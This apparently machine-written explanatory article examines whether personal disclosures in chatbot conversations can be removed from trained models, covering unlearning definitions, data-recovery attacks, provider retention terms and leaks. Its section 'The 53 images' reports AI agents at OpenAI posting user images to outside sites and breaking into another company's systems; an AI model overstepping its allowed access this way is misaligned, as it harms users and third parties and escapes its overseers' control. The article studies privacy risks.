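# Can sensitive personal disclosures be reliably removed from trained language models?

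## What does it mean to remove a disclosure from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is a branch of computer science that studies how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Interest in it grew with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 17 lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data too, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that this is still debated. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the question more pressing because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many providers train on those conversations unless the user opts out.

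Suppose a woman named Mara tells a chatbot one night that, after four years sober, she has relapsed and has hidden it from her sister. She gives her name, and her phone number in case the chatbot can arrange a call from a counsellor. She never raises the subject again, and a week later she deletes the chat. Whether her disclosure is then gone depends on whether and how it was used in training before she deleted it, and on what counts as removal.

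### How text changes the weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program runs real text through the model and scores each prediction against the token that actually followed. The score, called the loss, for a sequence $x$ of $N$ tokens is

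$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose Mara's message includes "my sister doesn't know". If the model gives "know" a probability of 0.3 at that point, the token adds about 1.2 to the sum. A digit of her phone number, with a one-in-ten chance, adds about 2.3.

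The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After the step, "know" is a little more probable in that context, and so are her digits. Her chat leaves a small shift spread over the weights, not a copy of the sentence. That shift is mixed with the shifts from every other text in the same batch, and later updates change the weights many more times.

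In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) show that the change in the loss on a given sequence at each training step splits exactly into contributions from each text in the batch, the momentum of earlier steps, and weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Each contribution depends on how sensitive the loss on that sequence is to movement of the weights, how large the movement is, and the angle between the movement and the direction that would lower the loss fastest. So training on a stranger's chat can strengthen the model's memory of Mara's chat, weaken it, or leave it unchanged. For large models, the researchers had to approximate the contributions by simulating single updates at saved checkpoints and leaving out momentum.

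Conversations can enter training at several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which can include chat logs, with a loss on every word Mara typed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, and developers often count only the chatbot's replies in the loss. Mara's words then serve as context, and the model trains directly on the private details only where the reply repeats them ("I'm sorry about the relapse, Mara"). In reinforcement learning or preference training, the model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and the training program makes the better-scored replies more likely. Mara's message may be the prompt, and her thumbs-up may supply the score. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on conversations. *How Do You Use Personal Data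 in Model Training?*, a help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, lists material users send through the feedback buttons as possible training data.

### Why there is no record to erase

An engineer can delete Mara's message from a database by finding its row, but a model's weights contain no such row. The weights that make "know" likely after "my sister doesn't" also affect the model's predictions in other sentences about sisters and secrets. Bogen and colleagues conclude that one training example cannot be cleanly identified and deleted from a model's parameters, and Anthropic likewise tells people who make privacy requests that models "do not store text like a database". According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), even a paragraph that a model can recite word for word has no single location, because recall depends on many trigger phrases that are entangled with the model's general command of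 language.

Some evidence points the other way. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and found that memorisation was spread across the whole model but concentrated in the lower layers. They then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to memorisation. In a model with a billion weights, zeroing fewer than one in ten thousand stopped it from reciting the memorised sequences they had sampled, with little damage to its predictions on other text.

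That probably isn't a record, though it looks like one. In models of up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head (a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones) could have the same effect, which suggests that the researchers had disrupted a mechanism shared by many memories. They also tested only whether the model, given the first 32 tokens of a sequence, would continue with the next 32 exactly. A model could fail that test and still answer a question about whether Mara relapsed.

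### Four things "removed" can mean

With no record in the weights to point at, people use the word "removed" for quite different outcomes:

1. *Record deletion*: the company has erased the chat from its stores.
2. *Silence*: the model no longer outputs the disclosure.
3. *Unrecoverability*: nobody with a stated level of access and effort can get the disclosure out of the model.
4. *Retraining equivalence*: the model is the one that would exist had the company never trained on the chat.

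Retraining equivalence has a formal definition, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, in this case Mara's chat. Training is partly random, since the order of the examples varies from run to run, so the same data can yield many different models. The comparison is therefore between probability distributions over models. *Exact unlearning* is a procedure whose output $\Theta'$ has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on everything except $F$:

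$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F}).$$

*Approximate unlearning* asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big) \le \tau.$$

Whether a model counts as having had a disclosure removed can depend on how its distance from the retrained model is measured. The measure can compare the models' weights or only their outputs over some set of prompts, and a model may pass a test of outputs while its weights remain far from the retrained model's. One common measure borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can change the outcome of training.

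Retraining without the chat achieves exact unlearning by construction, but it is too expensive to do for one person's request to a large model. Practical methods instead edit the existing model, usually by training it further to make the forget set less probable. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) note in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that such methods lack formal guarantees, so methods called "approximate" often have no established $\tau$.

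Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for retraining equivalence. They would call teaching a model to answer "I don't know" about Mara a change of behaviour. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish methods that aim to remove information from methods that aim to suppress it, where the model stops producing the information but may still hold it in its weights. They don't dismiss suppression, which may be enough for a filter for dangerous knowledge, though data protection law may demand more.

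### Who might look

Unrecoverability means little until someone fills in the access and the effort. Four kinds of people matter for Mara.

An *ordinary user* types questions into the chatbot. Most have never heard of Mara, but her sister can include Mara's name and number in a question as a hint.

A *determined outsider with black-box access* also sees only outputs, but sends thousands of automated queries, rewords them, switches languages, and reads token probabilities where the provider's interface exposes them. The outsider may also have saved results from an earlier version of the model.

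*Someone holding the weights* has white-box access. This could be anyone who downloads an openly released model, a thief, or an auditor working with the provider's consent. They can inspect the model's internal values while it processes a prompt about Mara, or train it further to recover lost material.

*The provider itself* has the weights, usually older versions too, and possibly the chat. Of the four parties, it is the best placed to find a trace of the disclosure, which it has promised to remove.

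Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call information inaccessible only relative to a specified family of methods for recovering it. They add that testing can never certify inaccessibility, since an untested method may succeed.

### How one can hold while the next fails

Companies promise record deletion most readily. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that a user deletes leaves the company's back-end systems within 30 days and is not used in future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training. If Mara had allowed training and a run had picked up her chat in the week before she deleted it, the company could keep its promise in full while the model still produced her phone number. Storage deletion also has exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file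 retention in ChatGPT* exempts from the 30-day schedule any chat that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons.

Suppose the provider edits the model, and it no longer gives useful answers to questions about Mara. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information can still be recovered after this kind of edit. The researchers invented 400 people with postcodes, blood types and other details, trained a model until it had memorised them, and applied standard unlearning methods to some of the details. After one method, direct questions about postcodes produced nonsense. The researchers then looked at the model's scores for letters and digits only and picked the *least* likely character at each position, which recovered up to 97% of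 the postcodes. The method had lowered the correct characters' scores so far that they ranked last, which made them as easy to find as if they had ranked first. The attack needs access to the model's scores, so an ordinary user would not notice that the postcodes were recoverable. Hu and colleagues also trained the model on several rewordings of each question, which is far more exposure than Mara's single mention.

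Whether a disclosure seems to have been removed can even depend on the language of the question. Lizzo and Heck describe a Llama 3 model from which researchers had unlearned invented facts in English. In a statistical comparison with a model that had never seen the facts, it passed on questions in English, Spanish and Italian but failed on questions in Hindi script. Failing that comparison is weaker evidence that the facts remain than a recovered answer would be, but it suggests that testing only in the language Mara used may not be enough.

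Unrecoverability can hold without retraining equivalence. Suppose no outsider who sees only the model's outputs can extract anything about Mara. The model may still differ from one trained without her data. Goel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal values of Llama models after unlearning, and the classifiers could still identify which texts belonged to the forget set. This reveals that a text was in the set, but not what it said. More general effects of the removed text can also survive. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised mathematical reasoning, which may stop reproducing the solutions but keep the skill it gained from them. Similarly, Mara's chat, along with thousands like it, may have shaped how the model replies to anyone who confesses a relapse.

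Whether that last trace matters depends on her complaint. If she fears that her sister will find out, a faint effect on how the model responds to people in distress does her no harm. If she objects to the company training on her disclosure without her agreement, only retraining equivalence resolves her complaint. Bogen and colleagues make the corresponding point about law, that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant where the problem is lack of consent.

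Retraining equivalence does not guarantee the other three. A company can retrain without the chat and still keep the chat in its legal archive. Retraining can also expose what it removes, as Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on a set of texts, then retrained it without a tenth of them, and played an attacker who had kept the old model and knew the first half of each removed text. The new model alone completed 0.4% of the removed texts exactly, and the old model alone completed 10.1%. Using the difference between the two models as a guide raised the figure to 22.4%, because that difference points towards the removed texts.

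Even if no earlier version exists, a model retrained without Mara's data can produce something close to her secret. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who types in facts about a person whose data the developer has removed. The model then correctly infers something about that person's health from data about similar people who stayed in the training set. If Mara's sister writes that Mara has stopped going to meetings and avoids the family, the model may well suggest a relapse. The effect on her sister could be much the same as if the model had revealed Mara's disclosure. No unlearning method can prevent this, because none of Mara's data is left to unlearn.

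### Why the story is harder than the phone number

Mara disclosed a number and a story, and all four meanings are easier to apply to the number. It has one correct value, as does a postcode, so Hu and colleagues could score a recovered postcode by counting wrong characters. Nobody can work out one person's number from another's. An engineer can search a training set for ten digits, but Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that people also spell digits out in words, which a simple search would miss.

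The same disclosure can appear in different words and in texts written by other people. Brown and colleagues imagine Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. If every message Alice wrote is deleted, Bob's reply asking about custody of the children still reveals the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation doesn't remove what Bob has since told Charlie in another one. Similarly, Mara's sister might later ask the same chatbot what to do about a relative who has started drinking again. Her chat would contain Mara's secret, and deleting Mara's own chat would not remove it. Exact unlearning needs a precise list of the examples in $F$, so someone has to decide whether the sister's chat is on it.

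Even Mara's own words can be difficult to find. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before training on them, which protects her from anyone browsing the data. It may also mean a later search has to go by content, and "relapsed" and "sister" will match a great many people. Checking that the disclosure is gone is no easier, because tests for free text usually measure how many words an answer shares with the original. A model that replied "Mara has had trouble staying sober and her family hasn't heard" would share few words with what she typed but still reveal everything she disclosed.

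## Which private conversations are used for training, and how have they leaked?

Like Mara's chat, real chats often combine a phone number with a story. Their exposure depends on whether the provider trains on them, how long it keeps copies, and who can access those copies.

### What people tell chatbots

Much of the early evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its makers offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their logs. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 of the English conversations, taking only one per IP address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They used a commercial Microsoft detector to find personally identifiable information (PII) such as names, email addresses and account numbers.

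The detector flagged something in more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's makers had already used a simpler, rule-based tool to remove PII. That figure overstates how much people confide. Most of the flags were names of people and organisations, and many names appeared in stories that users had asked the models to write, where it is hard to tell invented characters from real people. The detector also mistook fragments of computer code for web addresses. None of the strings it marked as international bank account numbers was one, but most were access tokens for online services, which are also secret. One string it marked as a passport number was real.

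The detector also found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where users may not have been thinking about privacy. One programmer's code, for example, had a full name and a work email address in a comment at the top.

Mireshghallah and colleagues were more worried about what the detector missed. It found nothing when a user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing. It caught the first names in a work message about a price negotiation but not the deal, and the characters' names in a request for an erotic story but not what the request revealed about the user's sexual preferences. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 label each conversation for sensitive topics such as health, money, relationships, sex and mental health. They checked 20 conversations per topic by hand, dropped one unreliable topic, and found that the remaining labels were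 right 87% of the time on average. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned something sensitive that was not PII.

A detector of this kind would probably catch the name and phone number in Mara's message, but it would miss the four years of sobriety, the relapse and the secret kept from her sister.

The topic labels also don't reliably identify disclosures, because people can ask about a sensitive topic without revealing anything about themselves. GPT-4 labelled 4.1% of conversations as healthcare, and the researchers' printed example is a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia, which may or may not reveal something about the person asking. The sample is also skewed. The researchers point out that some people may have used WildChat to hide their activity from OpenAI, which would inflate the share of erotic and forbidden requests.

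A newer study, *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), collected 102,627 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in August 2025 and analysed 100,342 of them. People had shared these chats through public links, which search engines had indexed and web archives had preserved. The study discarded the chatbots' replies and used fixed patterns to find structured items such as email addresses, which it replaced with scrambled placeholders. A language model then read the rest in context for details such as a mention of an illness, or a town and a job title that together identify one person.

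They judged that 8,131 conversations, or 8%, put someone's privacy at risk. Identifiers accounted for 49% of these, locations for 40%, finance for 4% and health for 3%. The method's labels matched those of expert annotators 77.5% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

The gap between 70% and 8% comes mostly from what the researchers counted. A detector that flags every name will flag most conversations, while a judge looking for details that could hurt someone will flag far fewer. People can also review a chat before sharing it. The users in both samples had agreed, at least formally, to let others read their words, whereas Mara thought nobody would read hers. Confessions like hers may well be more common in ordinary private logs, but only the providers can count them.

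*Chatbot Confessions* also reports that conversations longer than 15,000 characters carried a privacy risk 2.5 times as often as short ones. Longer chats have more room for a slip, which could explain that difference, but not why 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people become less careful as a conversation deepens.

### Which chats go into training

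Providers of most consumer chatbots train on users' chats unless users opt out. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compares four providers' terms and describes Anthropic as the last to adopt this default. Anthropic had previously trained on consumer chats only when users reported them to the company. In September 2025 it told users that unless they opted out by September 28, it would train on their conversations and coding sessions and keep them for five years instead of 30 days.

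The table gives the terms as they stood that month, according to Mireshghallah and Li.

| Provider | Trains on consumer chats by default? | Usual retention | What outlasts an opt-out or a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, after the September 2025 change | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out | Chats sent with feedback, up to 10 years; prompts flagged as unsafe, up to 2 years, and their safety scores, up to 7 |
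| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, on free and Plus accounts | 30 days after deletion | Chats sent with feedback, which OpenAI may train on; chats kept for legal or security reasons |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, for users aged 18 or over | 18 months | Feedback and chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years |
| xAI (Grok) | Yes, for all users of the social network X | No standard period listed | Anything already used to train a model |

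OpenAI's default was the same a year later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, explains that ChatGPT users who object must turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI doesn't train on data from business and enterprise accounts, or from developers who connect to its models directly, unless an administrator opts in. In 2025, ChatGPT Plus and the paid consumer versions of Claude had the same training default as the free versions, so an ordinary subscription didn't exclude an individual's data by default.

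Opting out also has an exception that is easy to trigger by accident. If a user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, whatever the user's settings. Anthropic treated feedback similarly. Suppose Mara had opted out, then given a thumbs-up to a kind reply about her relapse. Her name, number and story would all have become eligible for training. Mireshghallah and Li add that ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies side by side and asks which is better, and that choosing one has the same effect.

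App developers can also make the choice for their users, since many apps send users' messages to a large provider's model. Mireshghallah and Li note that OpenAI has offered developers free daily use in exchange for sharing this traffic, and that OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, has offered free models that log every prompt and reply. If Mara had confided in a sobriety app instead of ChatGPT, the app's developer could have opted in to sharing her messages, and she would have had no obvious way to find out.

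### What deleting a chat reaches

In 2025, Google took up to two months to erase a deleted chat, and its encrypted backups could last up to six months. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" mode keeps conversations out of the user's history, but OpenAI still kept copies for up to 30 days.

Some copies of a conversation remain after the user deletes it. Google employed people to read and annotate some Gemini conversations, so a stranger may already have read a disclosure like Mara's. Google disconnected those conversations from the user's account and kept them for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. Anthropic excluded feedback and safety-flagged chats from deletion. Providers used automated classifiers to decide what to flag, and Mireshghallah and Li object that users cannot see the criteria.

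In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including those that users had deleted. The order was still in force when Mireshghallah and Li wrote in September. It covered most ChatGPT users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but exempted enterprise customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

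Opting out later also doesn't affect data already submitted or used in training. Anthropic gave users no way to withdraw conversations they had submitted as feedback, and xAI could not remove data from a model it had already trained. European regulators made X delete data it had unlawfully processed for Grok between May and August 2024, but only for European users.

### Leaks from storage and shared links

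Most known chat leaks have had little to do with what a model learned. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. According to Mireshghallah and Li, a breach the next month at OmniGPT, a smaller chatbot service, exposed over 34 million messages, and a flaw in Meta's chatbot that came to light in July let users see other people's prompts. They also report that more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details have appeared on criminal marketplaces. Anyone with a user's login details could read that user's chat history.

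Courts can also demand stored chats. Doctors and lawyers owe confidentiality to the people they serve, but the law has established no such protection for what someone tells a chatbot. If Mara were in a custody dispute, the other side's lawyers might ask for her chats.

Users also exposed conversations themselves, often without realising it. ChatGPT's "Share" feature created a link to a conversation, with an optional box that made it "discoverable". A warning beside the box said the chat might appear in search engines, but Vice's *ChatGPT briefly made chat logs accessible via Google search yikes* describes it as faint and tiny. Conversations about sex lives, drug use and family trouble then appeared in Google results. They carried no account names, but often contained enough detail for a reader to guess who was talking. Grok users made more than 370,000 conversations searchable in much the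 same way, by pressing a share button.

After a public backlash, the companies began removing shared chats from search results. Web archives had already saved many of them, which allowed Mollaeefar and colleagues to collect the chats they studied. A company that deletes a shared chat can only ask others to delete their copies.

### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a young woman, is the case that looks most like a model revealing its training data. Its maker, Scatter Lab, also ran a dating-advice app, where users submitted excerpts of their conversations on KakaoTalk, Korea's dominant messaging service, to get advice on their relationships. The company used those conversations to build Luda. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that the app's users found out after the chatbot began giving people's names, addresses and bank account numbers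 in its answers.

Scatter Lab replied that its users had consented. Kim writes that the company had only told them it would use their data, without giving them a choice. It also hadn't asked the other person in each conversation. A woman who sent the app her chats with her boyfriend for advice was sharing his words as well as her own, much as Mara's chat disclosed something about her sister.

Luda revealed these details by sending stored messages, not by reciting text it had memorised in training. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used the conversations in two ways. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion lines from some 600,000 people, without first removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Separately, it stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties as a bank of possible replies. When someone wrote to Luda,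 the model used its training to pick a sentence from the bank, then sent it more or less as a woman had typed it to someone she knew.

So the leak came from stored data, and deleting the bank of replies would have ended it. Luda's users had no way to know this, because a stranger's address looks the same on the screen whether a chatbot retrieves it or generates it from its weights.

In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, roughly $93,000 at the time. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in favour of users who had sued the company. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, meaning that it had replaced identifying details, and that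 training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have exempted it from needing consent.

Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reported in July 2025 that the court had awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per affected user. Scatter Lab has appealed, but Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective. According to the summary, the company was at fault for how it had come to use the conversations. That reasoning doesn't depend on Luda having repeated anyone's address, so it could also apply to a company whose chatbot never leaks anything.

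### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites or running code. The disclosure came in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page named after a July episode in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reported that in 53 instances the data included images that people had put into ChatGPT, which the agents posted to image-hosting sites. She called it the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

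The links were unlisted, but anyone with the address could open an image. OpenAI got the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still working on the rest at the end of September. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company found that the vast majority of the exposed data had not come from users. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that the number 53 could mean 53 pictures, or 53 people who had each uploaded several.

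Reports differ on whether these people had agreed to let OpenAI use their data. *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, describes them as users who had authorised this, while Mills describes them as users who had not opted out. Both descriptions fit the same people, because ChatGPT's setting allows training until the user turns it off.

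OpenAI had tried to make the images anonymous. Before training, it removes account details, then uses a program called Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. The company said it could no longer link the images to accounts, but a face or a recognisable living room can be enough to identify someone. Constantin notes that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that its anonymised data may still contain personal details. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people.

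Unlinking protects Mara from a curious employee, but if it leaves OpenAI unable to tell whose image an agent posted, the company presumably can't warn her.

The agents posted the images before August, when OpenAI tightened security in its research environment. The images were in the data that OpenAI had given them to work with, and the agents had a connection to the outside world, so they could post the images without having memorised them. Even a perfect unlearning method applied to every OpenAI model would not have prevented the leak, because the risk came from keeping the training data where agents could reach it.

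### Is memorisation the wrong thing to study?

None of these leaks came from a model's weights. Mireshghallah and Li see that as evidence that privacy research has the wrong priorities. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% dealt with models leaking their training data. Another 43.6% dealt with the exposure of whole chats, but mostly through techniques such as training or running models without pooling everyone's data, which do little about a confusing consent screen or a court order. Less than 8% covered the other problems they consider urgent: agents that pass on private data (2.0%), models that infer private facts from innocent text, and models that gather scattered public facts about one person.

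They also think the danger from memorisation is exaggerated. Pre-training passes over an enormous, varied collection of text only a few times, and researchers can usually extract a passage word for word only if it appeared repeatedly. A sentence that appears once on one web page is probably safe from that kind of attack.

Their argument for dismissing memorisation mostly concerns text scraped from the web, though, and they make an exception for cases like Mara's chat. They regard memorisation during fine-tuning as a real risk because fine-tuning uses smaller datasets, repeats them more often, and comes late enough that later training is less likely to overwrite what the model memorised. They add that fine-tuning commonly includes data from users.

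Counting papers is also a poor guide to where the danger lies, because research concentrates on problems without a known solution. Removing something from trained weights is one of those problems, whereas a competent engineer could have secured DeepSeek's open database with existing methods. Leaks from weights may also be harder to notice. A security researcher can find an exposed database and report it, but someone who extracts a phone number through ordinary-looking questions may leave no recognisable sign of a leak. Researchers have extracted private text from models under test conditions, so the lack of a famous incident is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

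The best reply to Mireshghallah and Li is that a company can delete a stored copy of the data but can't remove the data from a model's weights without retraining. Scatter Lab could erase its bank of replies, DeepSeek could close its database, and OpenAI could ask image hosts to take pictures down. But in Mireshghallah and Li's own account of Grok, xAI could not remove data from a model it had trained. A leak from storage is often sudden and large, but the company can usually find its source and shut it, whereas what a model has learned stays for as long as anyone uses the model.

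The reply is weaker in practice because stored copies often aren't deleted. Companies keep some for years, courts order them to keep others, and archives hold copies that no company controls. In the first months after Mara's confession, the stored chat is probably the greater danger to her, because it contains her exact words and anyone who breaks into the right system can read them without knowing anything about machine learning. Once the company has erased the chat, the greater danger is any model trained on it. If the company released that model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them.

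## When does a model memorise something a person said only once?

Mara's one chat can leak from storage even if a model learned nothing from it, but it can leak from the weights only if training left some trace of it there. Mireshghallah and Li thought that researchers could usually extract a passage word for word only if it appeared repeatedly in the training data, and experiments mostly support this. Whether a model memorises Mara's chat still depends on how developers split and repeat it, when the model trains on it, and whether the training loss covers her own words.

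### What counts as once

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, gave a definition that later work still uses. A string $s$ of $N$ tokens is extractable from a model $f_\theta$ if some prompt $c$ makes it the model's most likely continuation of that length:

$$s = \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s' \mid c).$$

Let $n(s)$ be the number of training examples that contain $s$, however often each one repeats it. The model has *k-eidetically memorised* $s$ if $s$ is extractable and

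$$n(s) \le k.$$

Memorisation is worrying when $k$, the number of training documents that contain a string, is low. A model learns to spell "Wednesday" from millions of documents, but a phone number that it can reproduce from a single document probably belongs to one person. Mara typed her number in one chat and nobody copied it, so $k = 1$ for her number.

The definition of memorisation is based on how many documents contain a string, not how many times the string occurs. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output random strings that each appeared on only one web page, but the nine they list occurred between 10 and 311 times on their page. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 epochs, or full passes over the data, so the model saw even the least repeated string about 120 times. Another page repeated some web links more than others. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced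 every link that occurred at least 33 times, and none of the three listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. Over 12 epochs, a model would see a link that occurs 33 times roughly 400 times.

Preparing chat data for training can also repeat a message that a person sent only once. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied booking assistants whose developers make each turn of a conversation a separate training example that includes everything said before it. They found that this repetition increased memorisation. If Mara's chat ran to ten more replies and a provider prepared it in the same way, her opening message would appear in all ten examples.

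### Measuring a faint trace

A model may never recite Mara's number and still rank it above almost every other number. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a measure called *exposure* to detect this. They planted a canary, a made-up secret such as "The random number is 281265017", in a model's training data. After training, they ranked every possible number by the probability the model gave it in the canary's place. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible secrets and the true one comes $r$-th, then

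$$\text{exposure} = \log_2|\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 r.$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 30. If the true number ranks first, $\log_2 1 = 0$ and the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, $\log_2 1000$ is about 10, which leaves 20 bits. Someone guessing in the model's order would then need a thousand tries, whereas random guessing would take half a billion on average. A number that the model never trained on typically ranks in the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of 1 bit.

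In a small model trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, one planted nine-digit number reached the maximum exposure, and a search program then found it in about 100,000 queries. The model had gone over this text repeatedly. Exposure was 3 bits after one pass through a tenth of the same text and 8 bits after three. The result was very different for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on about a billion word sequences. A planted sequence that appeared once left no measurable trace, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits.

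Exposure ranks a secret against a complete list of alternatives, and nobody can write that list for a story like Mara's. "Relapsed", "started drinking again" and "isn't sober any more" would all be correct, but the ranking would count them as different answers. Some alternatives are also likelier than others to begin with. After "four years sober, and last month I", a model that never trained on her chat might rank "relapsed" first, because many other people have written similar sentences. A high rank therefore wouldn't be enough to show that a model had memorised her disclosure.

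Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used multiple-choice tests instead. They planted chat logs under invented usernames that revealed each user's character only indirectly, then tested whether models could match a username to the right description out of ten. The models did little better than chance. In the reverse test, matching a description to one of ten usernames, a model with 8 billion weights chose correctly 34% of the time for chats planted 64 times, against 10% by guessing. These chats resemble Mara's story more than a planted number does, and even dozens of copies left only a weak link between usernames and descriptions. Wei and colleagues caution that any such test gives a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

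### Repetition, size, prompts and rarity

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies of a text in the training data, the model's size and the prompt's length, so each tenfold increase in one of these adds about the same amount of memorisation. When the researchers repeated the analysis on other families of models, the effect of size held up, but the effect of copies was less consistent because of quirks in the datasets. The same year, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel recommended removing duplicate text from training data to reduce the privacy risk.

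Wei and colleagues could measure the effect of repetition more precisely because they controlled it. They deleted any text that matched their planted passages from the training corpus, then inserted each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation increased with the number of copies and the size of the model. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) also found in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that extraction rises with both.

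The size of the corpus matters too. For text repeated the same number of times, Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less strongly than those trained on 100 billion. Commercial models train on far more text. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so one chat would make up a 150 times smaller share of its corpus than of Hubble's 100 billion tokens.

Even so, a single copy could have an effect. Models trained on the smaller corpus did better on some benchmark questions that Wei and colleagues had planted only once. Whether a trace shows up also depends on the test. With 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-weight model had a measurably lower loss on it, but the model didn't become noticeably more likely to recite the passage until there were 16 copies.

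Longer prompts make it easier to extract memorised text. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi, and given "pi is 3.14159", it continued with 799. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) that extraction improved sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens of the original text, and little after that. Wei and colleagues found something similar with biographies they planted in 16 copies. Their 8-billion-weight model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but far less often if it contained only the name. Mara's sister could prompt a model with Mara's name, but not with the sentences Mara typed around her confession.

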